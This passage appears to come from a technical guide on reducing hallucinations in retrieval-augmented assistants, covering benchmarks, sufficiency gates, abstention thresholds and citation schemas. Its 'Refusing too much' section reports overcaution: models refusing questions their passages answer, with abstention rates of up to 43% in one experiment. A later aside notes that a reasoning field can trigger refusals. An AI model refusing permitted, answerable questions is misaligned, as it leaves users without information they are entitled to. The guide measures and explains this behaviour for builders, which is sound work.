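| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 96% | 36.2% |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between avoiding guesses without documents and keeping to documents when given them is about 0.05, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match and 0 that they are unrelated. Excluding the three Gemini models raises the correlation to about 0.75. Those three almost always guessed when they lacked the answer, but they were among the four best at keeping to a document.

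One possible explanation is that a Gemini model was one of the judges, since models tend to rate their own output more highly. But Vectara's detector also ranked a Gemini model first, so this bias probably doesn't fully explain the result. Among other developers' models, those that were more cautious in one setting did tend to be better grounded in the other, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence, because it depends on leaving out the exceptions after seeing the results.

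A model answering without documents avoids errors by declining when it doesn't know the answer, whereas a model summarising an article seldom has reason to decline and avoids errors by leaving out details that the article doesn't contain. A low closed-book error rate is a reason to shortlist a model, but the choice should depend on tests with documents.

### Whether reasoning models do worse

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Vectara's results supported the idea that they are less faithful to documents, since several well-known reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10% and a small, fast model ranked first. Similarly, on FACTS, the reasoning model o3 scored 36.2%, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 45.6%.

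But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are also reasoning models, and they were among the three best on FACTS. Vectara's researchers also got a different ranking when they changed the judge. Their paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describes problems with existing detectors and introduces FaithJudge, a language model that is given examples of hallucinations marked by people before it judges an answer. It covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the hallucination rate was 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528, compared with 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o. The tasks changed along with the judge, so it is hard to know which change altered the ranking.

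The models in these comparisons all differ in many ways besides reasoning. Fan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in otherwise similar models. Reasoning lowered the average failure rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek's reasoning version did no better than its ordinary one (76.8% against 75.8%). More reasoning didn't always help. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Its answers also contained more claims and references as reasoning increased, which gave it more opportunities to make an error.

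These comparisons are better controlled, but the models had no documents. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that reasoning models are less faithful. A builder who can set the model's reasoning effort can run the same test at two settings to see which works better with the actual documents.

### Measuring one's own system

No public test uses the company's travel policy, its search engine or its employees' questions, so a builder needs to measure the system separately. A few hundred answers are enough for a useful measurement.

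The test questions should be a random sample from the system's logs, including misspelled and badly phrased ones. Before launch, the builder can ask future users to write some. Questions that developers write themselves tend to use the documents' vocabulary, which makes the search look better than it is. Some tests should include whole conversations. Fan and colleagues found that failures became more common in later turns on tasks that required citations, and that 3 to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later.

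The sample also needs enough unanswerable questions. A builder can create them as Roig did, by removing a detail from the documents or asking about something that doesn't exist. The first method is probably the better test. In a separate experiment without documents, Fan and colleagues found that models declined questions about invented artworks and papers more often than questions about real but obscure ones. A question about the meal limit in Atlantis may therefore be too easy, while one about Japan, with the Tokyo memo removed and S2 still in the index, is much closer to the failure the builder is worried about.

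If 10% of real questions are unanswerable, a random sample of 400 will contain about 40 of them, too few to estimate their failure rate precisely. The builder can instead test 200 of each kind and weight the results by each kind's share of real questions. Suppose the assistant gives an unsupported answer to 2% of the answerable questions and 25% of the unanswerable ones. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 25% = 4.3%, and unanswerable questions account for more than half of the failures.

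For each answer, the software should save the passages that the model received. A person then splits the answer into claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or missing from the passages. They should count abstentions separately, because otherwise a system that declined every question would get a perfect score. This count should distinguish abstentions that were right from those where the passages contained the answer.

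Labelling claims is slow. Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed around ten hours for about 120 claims, mainly because they had to read academic papers. Short policy passages take less time, but 400 answers with 12 claims each would still require 4,800 labels. Fan and colleagues saved effort by checking five claims from each answer. That is enough to estimate the error rate per claim, but it misses some of the answers that contain an error.

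Suppose the builder finds an unsupported claim in 32 of 400 answers, or 8%. The usual approximate 95% interval for a rate p in a sample of n answers is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives 8% ± 2.7 points, or about 5.3% to 10.7%. If a new prompt then produces errors in 6% of another 400 answers, the builder can't tell whether it helped, because the margin on the difference is about 3.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 8% to 6%, the builder would need roughly 2,500 answers from each version. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces that number, because the comparison no longer depends on which version got the harder ones.

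The formula doesn't work when a sample has no failures, because it gives a margin of error of zero. The builder can instead calculate which failure rates would make such a result unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 clean answers rule out rates above roughly 1% at the 95% confidence level. A small sample can show that a system fails often, but ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean answers.

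The builder also has to decide whether to report errors per claim or per answer, because the two can look very different. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported and an answer contains 12 independent claims, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99^12 = 11.4%

In practice, errors aren't independent. One false premise can cause several errors in the same answer, which leaves fewer answers with errors. With the same 1% rate per claim, the share of answers with an error could be anywhere from 1%, if every claim in the bad answers is unsupported, to 12%, if no answer has more than one unsupported claim. The interval for the rate per claim also has to allow for errors that occur together, because the 4,800 claims from 400 answers aren't independent trials.

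## Deciding whether the retrieved text can answer the question

Even if only one question in ten has no answer in the documents, those questions can cause more than half of an assistant's errors. The software can try to catch them by testing, after the search, whether the retrieved passages contain an answer. If they don't, it sends a fixed reply, such as "The travel policy doesn't give this figure", without passing the question to the model.

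If the retrieved text fails this test, the system doesn't send the question to the model, so the model can't make up an answer. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model can still misinterpret a passage that contains it. The test can also reject questions that the documents do answer.

### Why a relevant passage may not be enough

The gate that takes the least compute uses the similarity score the search has already calculated, and closes if the best passage scores below a threshold. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) reports that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building RAG systems, filter passages with fixed thresholds of this kind.

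A similarity score mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. Passage S2 is on the same subject as the Japan question, so it should score well even though it contains no figure. The Tokyo memo on "per diem rates" contains the figure but could score lower.

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) measured the problem on a small RAG system, using 100 questions of each of three types. The best passage's score averaged 0.60 for answerable questions, 0.56 for unanswerable questions on topics the documents covered, and 0.44 for questions on other topics. Thresholds that kept 91% of the answerable questions rejected 88% of the off-topic ones, but only 28% of the unanswerable ones on covered topics. A travel assistant could use thresholds like these to turn away questions about parental leave, but they would probably let the Japan question through.

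Other scores can do better, but not reliably. Researchers compare them by AUROC, the probability that a random answerable question scores higher than a random unanswerable one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), embedding similarity reached 0.69 on one dataset and a re-ranker 0.63, while a model trained to find answers in text and detect their absence reached 0.86. On another dataset, the re-ranker scored highest, at 0.83, and the answer-finding model lowest, at 0.70. The re-ranker and the answer-finding model each did best on the dataset it was trained on, so a builder can't rely on a score or threshold copied from someone else's system.

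For some systems, no threshold works. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where about 20% of the retrieved chunks were relevant. Raising the threshold increased that share to only 41% and discarded most of the relevant chunks.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says a gate should instead test whether the context is sufficient, meaning that there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the retrieved text. AIS checks whether a source supports a finished sentence, but this test needs only the question and the passages, so software can apply it before the model generates an answer.

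"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, which for the Japan question is an amount of money. S2 doesn't give an amount, so the context is insufficient. Adding the Tokyo memo makes it sufficient, even if the memo is out of date, because the definition allows the context to be wrong. Two conflicting memos would be insufficient unless something in the text showed which one applied. Joren and colleagues use the example "What country does Ali live in?" The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient, because it shows that the Paris in question is in France.

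To see whether a model could apply the definition, people labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts. Many of the insufficient contexts mentioned a name from the question. The researchers then prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any assumptions in the original question, answer them, and output 1 or 0. It agreed with the human labels 93% of the time when the prompt included a worked example, and 87% without one. The published rates imply eight errors with the example: four insufficient contexts accepted and four sufficient ones rejected. FLAMe, a cheaper model, also rejected four sufficient contexts but accepted ten insufficient ones. (The FLAMe prompt printed in the paper swaps the descriptions of the two labels, so builders shouldn't copy it unchanged.)

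Joren and colleagues also had several models answer these questions. The table gives percentages of the 63 questions with text that people labelled sufficient and of the 52 with text that they labelled insufficient.

| | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
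| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Claude made the fewest errors when the context was sufficient, but more than twice as many as GPT-4o when it was insufficient. Insufficient context can also lead to more wrong answers than no context. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the work, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

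A perfect gate would have blocked every answer in the "insufficient" columns, including the correct ones. For GPT-4o, it would have blocked 12 correct answers to prevent 8 wrong ones. On larger public datasets, leading models answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is too heavy-handed.

This objection is weaker for a builder who wants grounded answers, because many of the lost answers came from the model's memory or from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. A travel assistant shouldn't be giving those. But some of the lost answers were reasonable inferences that the labelling model had failed to follow, and losing them is a real drawback.

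Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the answering model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past cases, turns the two signals into a probability of error, and the software abstains when that probability is too high. On one dataset, with Gemini 1.5 Pro answering about 70% of the questions, this raised accuracy among answered questions by more than 5% compared with using confidence alone. For Gemma on a harder dataset, the sufficiency label had no weight in the fitted formula. The combined method also has to run after the model has drafted an answer, so it loses the guarantee that comes from withholding the question.

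### Penalising both kinds of mistake

A gate that never opens prevents every fabrication, so a test of gates also has to count the answers they lose. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, do this with Trust-Score, the average of separate scores for refusals, answers and citations. The refusal part is

F1_GR = (F1_ref + F1_ans) / 2

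Each F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For refusals, P is the share of refusals that were right, and R is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. F1_ans is calculated the same way for answering answerable questions.

One of their test sets has 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable questions. A model that answers everything has a precision of 610/948 and a recall of 1, so its F1_ans is 78.3%. Its F1_ref is zero, so its overall score is 39.1%. A model that refuses everything scores 26.3%. These baselines depend on the mix of questions. On another set, where 793 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, refusing everything would score 44.2%, more than the 37.0% GPT-4 scored without an instruction to refuse. A builder should therefore calculate both baselines before interpreting a score.

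The published scores are enough to work out how many questions each model answered in the first set.

| | Answerable questions answered (of 610) | Unanswerable questions answered (of 338) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, default prompt | 598 | 281 |
| GPT-4, told to refuse | 583 | 240 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to refuse | 579 | 223 |
| Llama 3 8B, told to refuse | 13 | 1 |

The instruction made GPT-4 decline 41 more unanswerable questions and 15 more answerable ones, but GPT-4 still answered most of the questions it should have refused. The small Llama model refused almost everything. Song and colleagues improved small models considerably by training them on examples of correct refusals, but a builder who can't change the weights can't do this.

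### Comparing three gates

The underlying model can judge the passages itself with little extra computation, because the judgment can be part of the same request as the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) required small models to return a decision to answer or abstain, the answer, and a confidence from 0 to 100 in separate machine-readable fields. However, a model that mistakes S2 for an answer will also report that the context is sufficient.

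In that experiment, an instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading, and *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a similar result. The misleading case needs careful interpretation because the researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one and counted abstention as the only right response. That context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and a gate that checks only the passages can't be expected to detect a plausible false answer.

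A separate sufficiency classifier, such as the prompted Gemini model, doesn't share the answering model's blind spots, but it adds at least one model call and a delay to every question. A classifier that reads long contexts in pieces needs several calls and can miss an answer split across two pieces.

The published error rates allow a rough comparison. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and the model, already told to abstain, gives unsupported answers to 25% of those and to 2% of the answerable ones. Assume it answers the remaining answerable questions correctly. In the table below, the score threshold has the error rates from *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, and the classifier has those of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column subtracts three points for each unsupported answer.

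| Gate | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Answerable questions withheld | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgment | 882 | 43 | 0 | 753 |
| Score threshold added | 803 | 34 | 81 | 701 |
| Sufficiency classifier added | 825 | 19 | 58 | 768 |

The score threshold does more harm than good here, because it withholds answers to 81 answerable questions to prevent 9 errors. The classifier prevents more than half of the errors and scores slightly higher than the model alone. But this calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent of the model's. If the model gave an unsupported answer to every unanswerable question the classifier missed, the classifier's advantage would disappear. A gate is much more useful when unanswerable questions are common or errors are very serious. If each unsupported answer lost ten points, the model alone would score 452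 and the model with the classifier would score 635.

### Choosing the threshold

A gate that produces a score, rather than a yes or no, needs a threshold, and the builder can set one from labelled questions. The system first answers all of them with the gate switched off, while the software records the gate's score for each. A person marks which answers are supported. For any threshold τ, the builder can then calculate

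coverage(τ) = questions answered / all questions

error(τ) = unsupported answers / questions answered

Plotting error against coverage for every threshold gives the coverage-error curve. A useful gate has a curve that falls as coverage decreases, because the answers it withholds first are mostly bad. If the curve is flat, the gate withholds good and bad answers alike. A builder can compare two gates by their errors at the same coverage.

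*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) gives the figures for such a curve, where error means wrong answers. The table shows part of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last three columns are calculated from the others and are per 1,000 questions.

| τ | Coverage | Error | Correct | Wrong | Correct − 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 27.1% | 612 | 228 | −72 |
| 0.10 | 81.2% | 25.2% | 607 | 205 | −8 |
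| 0.20 | 77.8% | 23.2% | 598 | 180 | 58 |
| 0.30 | 74.3% | 21.0% | 587 | 156 | 119 |

Raising the threshold τ from 0.05 to 0.30 withholds 97 more answers, of which 72 were wrong and 25 correct. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, raising the threshold helps as long as more than a quarter of the newly withheld answers are wrong. Here about three quarters were, so the best threshold is probably above 0.30.

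The labelled set needs unanswerable questions that resemble the difficult real ones. *SURE-RAG* (2026) distinguishes irrelevant text from "hard-insufficient" evidence, which is on topic but lacks a fact or connection the question requires. S2 is hard-insufficient. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, the same similarity score had an AUROC of 0.97 on off-topic questions and 0.68 on unanswerable questions about covered topics, so a builder who tested only with off-topic questions would think the gate was nearly perfect. Another precaution is to build unanswerable questions from ones that models can already answer. The short-answer test in *RefusalBench* (2025) takes 100 questions that all the leading models under test had answered correctly and alters them so that the models should refuse, which makes it less likely that a failure merely reflects a hard question.

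The builder should choose the threshold on one half of the questions and measure the results on the other, since a threshold tends to look best on the questions used to choose it. Small samples still leave a lot of uncertainty. The similarity gate kept 91% of answerable questions on average over many random splits, but 77% or fewer in the worst 2.5% of splits. *CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal system with an insufficiency check before generation. Its main test set has 123 answerable questions and only 27 unanswerable ones. Even if a system handled all 27 correctly, its true failure rate on unanswerable questions could be about 10%.

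### Questions that the documents answer in part

An employee might ask, "What are the meal limits for domestic trips and for Japan?" S1 gives only one of these limits, $60. A gate that evaluates the question as a whole must either block the answer, which withholds the $60 limit, or allow it and risk the model inventing the other limit.

The standard definitions disagree about questions that the retrieved text only partly covers. Joren and colleagues count incomplete context as insufficient, while Song and colleagues count a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. The same gate could therefore appear too strict on one benchmark and too lenient on the other. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* points out that most tests score one answer per question, although a partly covered question requires the system to answer some parts and abstain on others.

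A builder can label such cases by whether support is full, partial or absent, and include quotations that another person can check, as *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) does for questions about Mexican financial regulation. At run time, the software can split the question, test each part, and send the model only the parts that pass. It then adds a fixed sentence about the rest. This takes more calls, and the splitting can go wrong when one part depends on another, as in "What is the limit in the country where the next sales conference takes place?"

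Even the plain Japan question has a partial answer, because S2 identifies who sets the limit. That is more useful to the employee than a bare refusal. When the gate closes, the software can display the text of S2 with a note that it doesn't give the figure. The employee then learns to ask the regional office, and the model can't add $75.

### Refusing too much

Models also refuse questions that their passages answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large open-weight reasoning model, abstained on 12% of questions despite having enough information. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to do so more often, probably because they couldn't work out the answer. Adding a strict gate to a model that already refuses this often makes the problem worse.

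Careless editing of the passages can have the same effect. *Signed but Steerable* describes an attempt to save time by giving the model only the three best sentences. The answer was still in the text 96% of the time, but abstentions on answerable questions rose from 13% to 43%, and correct answers fell from 75% to 44%. Restoring the neighbouring sentences reduced abstentions to 30% but doubled the wrong answers. The model apparently needed the surrounding text to recognise the answer.

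More recent experiments suggest that some models now abstain when retrieval is poor, whereas the 2024 models tended to guess. Joren and colleagues found that retrieved text made models abstain less, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate falling from 84% to 52%. In *MuninAI* (2026), a fixed set of five retrieved abstracts raised the abstention rate from 23% to 75% for Qwen3.6 and from 4% to 50% for Qwen3.8. When the search missed the right document, the models treated the abstracts as the only available evidence. This isn't a replication because the tasks and prompts differed, and the change may be due as much to the instructions as to the models.

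Whether such refusals are mistakes depends on what the builder wants. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model true but irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from them. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. It could recall, for example, that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) counts refusing a question the model can answer from memory as over-refusal, but a policy assistant should refuse when the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer.

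The builder can find out which refusals need fixing by saving the retrieved passages with each refusal and having a person check a sample. If the passages contained the answer, the gate or the model was too strict. If the answer was elsewhere in the collection, the search failed, and retrieving more text, as Rashtchian and Juan suggest, may help. Loosening the gate would not help, because if the search keeps missing the Tokyo memo, a looser gate sends S2 to the model, which may again reply "$75 a day".

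## Restricting what form an answer may take

If S2 reaches the model, the builder can still restrict the form of the answer. For example, software can require a source for every sentence, or display only text that it has itself copied from the documents. The table lists six structural constraints from loosest to strictest, each with an error it would allow.

| Constraint | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
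|---|---|---|
| A citation for every sentence | Every sentence has a source label | "$75 a day [S9]", when there is no S9 |
| A schema with claim, source and quotation fields | Software can find each claim and its source | An invented source or quotation in the right field |
| A closed list of source identifiers | The cited passage exists and was in the prompt | "$75 a day [S2]" |
| Quotations copied by software | The quotation matches the stored text | "$75 a day" next to an exact quotation of S2 |
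| Templates filled from a database | The figure matches a database record | The wrong record, or an outdated one |
| Passages without generated prose | Every word comes from the stored text | An irrelevant or outdated passage |

None of these makes an answer true, and only the last two stop the model from writing a figure of its own.

### A citation for every sentence

Under the loosest rule, the model must put a source label after each sentence, and a program rejects any answer with an unlabelled sentence. Barua and colleagues use a prompt like this in their legal system. They number the retrieved passages, require the model to cite them by number, and give it a fixed sentence for questions it can't answer. The program has to exempt that sentence, because a reply such as "The passages give no figure for Japan" has no passage to cite. Without the exemption, the program would reject that reply,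 which is the best one available, and accept an unsupported answer such as "$75 a day [S2]" because it has a label.

A single label can also cover claims that its source doesn't support. "Meals are limited to $60 a day on domestic trips and $75 in Japan [S1]" follows the rule, even though S1 supports only half of the sentence.

The model writes the source identifier as ordinary text, so it can invent one. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for builders, recommends putting special characters around each identifier and supplies code to extract it. The code checks only that the identifier consists of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. It would accept S9 even if no such passage existed, so the builder has to add a check that the passage exists. The guide's sample prompt tells the model never to invent identifiers, but the model can still do so.

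OpenAI advises builders to use a citation format close to the one its models were trained on. Unfamiliar formats lead to more citation errors, especially on complex tasks or when the model's reasoning effort is low. It also recommends citing whole passages, since exact line numbers are harder for a model to get right.

### Separate fields for claim, source and quotation

A builder can make answers easier to check by requiring JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. A schema defines which fields must appear and what kind of value each may contain. For the travel assistant, a claim might look like this:

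```
{
  "quotation": "Limits for international trips are set by the regional office.",
  "source": "S2",
  "claim": "The daily meal limit for trips to Japan is $75."
}
```

All the fields are there and the quotation is genuine, but the claim is still unsupported. The schema helps by pairing each claim with the passage a later check should compare it with.

The order of the fields may affect the answer. A model writes from beginning to end, so if the claim comes first, the model has already written $75 before it generates the quotation. Putting the quotation first at least makes the model write its evidence before the claim. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, fields appear in the order the schema gives. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same behavior, except that optional fields move to the end. A builder using Claude can keep a particular order by making every field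 required.

### Constrained decoding

A model that has only a prompt to go by sometimes leaves out a field or a bracket. Constrained decoding prevents this. The provider's software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next at each point in the output. At every step, it sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

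p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(allowed)

Here p(t) is the model's original probability for an allowed token t, and the sum covers all allowed tokens. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that open-source tools such as jsonformer did this for open-weight models before OpenAI offered it.

The same method can limit the source field to the identifiers of the retrieved passages. Suppose the search has returned S2 and S4, where S4 is a passage about hotels in Japan, and the model is about to name a source for "$75 a day". For simplicity, we treat each identifier as one token.

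| Identifier | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| S9, which does not exist | 0.60 | 0 |
| S2 | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 |
| S4 | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |

Without the constraint, a simple lookup would catch about 600 of every 1,000 such answers, because they cite S9, which doesn't exist. The other 400 would cite a real passage that doesn't support the claim. With the constraint, all 1,000 cite a real passage that doesn't support the claim, so the lookup catches none of them.

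Masking is more helpful when the model has the right source but garbles a long identifier, because the nearest permitted continuation is then probably correct. A label as short as S2 is hard to garble, so an invented one more likely means that the model had no source. With short labels, a builder may do better to let the model write any identifier and reject unknown ones afterwards. Both methods keep users from seeing nonexistent sources, but rejection also lets the builder detect when the model may have had no source.

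If the builder uses a closed list, short labels also save time. Anthropic's software needs extra time to compile a new schema, which it then stores for 24 hours after the last use. A list of document names would change with almost every question, requiring a new schema each time. The labels S1 to S5 can stay the same while the builder's software tracks which passage each one refers to. The library citeformer similarly numbers sources by position. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 listed values per schema, which is enough for the retrieved passages but may be too few for a company's whole collection.

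Despite the guarantee, output from either provider may not match the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches the length limit. Anthropic reports such a refusal with the same status code as a successful request, so the software also has to check why the model stopped. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of listed values either, so two identifiers should never differ only in their capitals.

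### Leaving room for "not in the sources"

A badly designed schema can cause a fabrication. Suppose the answer has a field for the daily limit that accepts only a number. Without this constraint, the model would start with "Not" (as in "Not specified") 90% of the time, with 75 in 6% of cases and with 60 in the remaining 4%. Constrained decoding removes "Not", which raises the probability of 75 to 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6 and that of 60 to 0.4. The model then has to give an amount when it would probably have abstained.

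Every field that the documents might not fill needs a permitted value meaning "not in the sources". OpenAI requires the model to fill in every field, but lets a field accept null, the JSON value for "nothing", instead of a number. A closed list of sources can include "NONE" for the same purpose. The prompt should explain when to use these values, because masking can't make a permitted value likely if the model gives it almost no probability.

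If each field can be empty independently of the others, the model can still return a claim of $75 with no source. The builder can prevent this by allowing only two kinds of record. One contains a quotation, a source and a claim, and the other contains only a description of the missing information. Both providers support such alternatives, but OpenAI doesn't allow them at the top level of a schema, so the builder has to put them inside another object.

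The model still decides which kind of record to use, so it can still mistake S2 for an answer and write $75.

### Quotations that software copies

When the model fills in a quotation field, it generates the text itself and can alter the source's wording. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a method developed at Invetech, a medical device design company, to avoid this. The software gives every chunk a unique reference when it indexes the documents. The prompt shows each chunk with its reference, and the model repeats the reference whenever it quotes. The software then discards the model's version of the quotation and inserts the stored text. If the reference isn't in the index, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

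The quotation therefore always matches the stored text. Yeung's interface displays it on a blue background to distinguish it from the model's own prose, and users reported that they understood the difference intuitively. But if the software garbled a table when it converted a PDF, the quotation will contain the same error. Yeung also notes that references are difficult to design when a collection contains several revisions of the same document. If the 2024 and 2026 travel policies share a reference, the software could quote the wrong one.

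Designers also have to decide how much text to quote at once. Yeung's basic version can display only whole chunks, so he recommends chunks about the length of a paragraph that begin and end where a reader would expect. Very short quotations can mislead even when they are exact. For example, "Up to $60 a day" is in S1, but without "domestic trips" it looks like an answer to the question about Japan.

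Willison (2024) points out that the model can still pick a misleading quotation or invent details in the surrounding text. The travel assistant could write "The limit is $75" above the full text of S2. This is still better than "$75 a day [S2]", because the employee can see without opening a link that the passage contains no figure. But employees in a hurry may not read the quotation, and Yeung himself warns that people tend to trust citations that look authoritative.

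### What model providers offer

Builders no longer have to write all of this software themselves, though the available options return very different output. Willison describes Anthropic's citation feature as handling the difficult parts of deterministic quoting, although the builder still has to find the relevant documents. OpenAI offers a search tool that adds citations, and it recommends a citation format for builders who retrieve passages themselves.

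| Feature | What the builder gets with each citation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, the builder's own search results | Source, title, full text of the cited blocks and their position |
| Anthropic, whole documents | Quoted text, document number, and a position given as characters, pages or blocks |
| OpenAI, file search | File identifier, filename and a position in the answer |
| OpenAI, recommended citation format | A source identifier that the model wrote, with line numbers if the prompt asks for them |

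Anthropic's *Search results* covers the version designed for RAG. The builder sends each passage with a title and a source and can divide it into blocks. Claude replies in segments and attaches citations to those that draw on a passage. Claude can only cite whole blocks, so smaller blocks give more precise citations. If the builder sends a travel policy as one block, any citation to it will quote the entire policy.

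The model outputs a short code, which Anthropic's software uses to find the quoted text. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* stated that this made citations ["guaranteed to contain valid pointers"] to the documents supplied.

The current version appears to have dropped that sentence, but it describes the same mechanism. Anthropic also states in a separate guide that the feature will not cite documents or locations the builder didn't provide. A builder can probably rely on this, and looking up each pointer takes almost no effort.

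Anthropic doesn't guarantee that every statement will have a citation. If the prompt asks for only JSON, the reply may contain few citations or none. A request that combines the citations feature with a strict schema returns an error, because citations have to go between pieces of text and the schema leaves no room for them. As a workaround, Anthropic suggests having Claude write one line per field, such as "Meal limit: $60", and having the builder's code check that every line has a value and a citation.

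A builder who needs a schema can get much the same result by combining it with Yeung's method. The schema requires a passage identifier for every claim, and the builder's software looks up the passage and copies its text.

Anthropic's feature also lets the builder attach background information to a document. Claude can read this information but can't cite it. If the builder puts the policy's effective date there, Claude may mention the date in its answer, but no quotation will support it. Anything users may need to verify should be in the document's text.

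OpenAI's *File search* describes a tool that searches files the builder has uploaded. The model decides whether to use it, so by default some answers may come from memory. In an example from OpenAI, each citation contains a file identifier, a filename and a numeric index. In *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, Steve, an OpenAI engineer, explains that the index marks where the citation belongs in the answer.

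These citations contain no quoted text, and the tool returns the retrieved passages only if the builder requests them. Builders should request them because the tool's documentation doesn't promise that the citations are valid, and without the passages, an employee who wants to check "$75 a day" would have to search the whole travel policy.

### Templates and extracted passages

A template also prevents the model from wording the answer. Suppose the company keeps its meal limits in a database with a country, an amount and a source document for each record. The model only turns the employee's question into a search for "meals" and "Japan". Software finds the record and inserts it into a sentence such as "The daily meal limit for [country] is [amount], according to [document]." If there is no record for Japan, the software displays a fixed sentence saying so. In either case, the model cannot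 add a figure such as $75.

The model can still request the wrong record. An employee travelling to Belfast needs the limit for the United Kingdom, but the model might look up Ireland and give a fluent, precise answer that is wrong. Showing the country in the answer gives the employee a chance to notice the mistake.

The database must also be correct. If a model extracted the records from the documents, it may have made the same mistakes it would make when answering questions. Still, it is far more practical for a person to check 200 records once than to check 10,000 answers a day. Templates therefore suit questions that many people ask in the same form, such as those about limits, deadlines and opening hours. They are little help with a question such as "Can I claim dinner if my flight home is delayed?"

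The strictest option is to show passages without any generated prose. The assistant then works much like a search engine, although a model can still choose which passages to show. *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* (2025) presents a system that selects exact excerpts and arranges them with templates. It can run offline on an ordinary processor, without a large language model, so it may be cheap to operate.

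The article's claim of "zero hallucinations" is true only in the sense that the system doesn't invent words. Extracts can still combine into a false statement. If a template placed "international trips" from S2 next to "up to $60 a day" from S1, every word would come from the source text, but the answer would be wrong. Selecting whole sentences or paragraphs reduces this risk.

Displaying S2 works fairly well for the employee travelling to Japan, but less well for other questions. An employee who asks about a three-day domestic trip would have to work out the $180 total, and one whose question involves four passages would have to read and reconcile all of them.

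### Whether strict formats make answers worse

A strict format might also reduce the quality of the answers a model does give, partly because the model may have to commit to a value before it has worked out the problem. This is less of a concern with current reasoning models. Anthropic, for example, applies the grammar only to the final output, so Claude can reason in ordinary text before filling in the fields.

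Some builders add a field to the schema where the model can reason. With Claude, a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may now trigger a refusal, so Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead. For a model without a separate reasoning stage, the builder can request a plain answer first and have a second call convert it to the schema. The second call adds time and can introduce errors.

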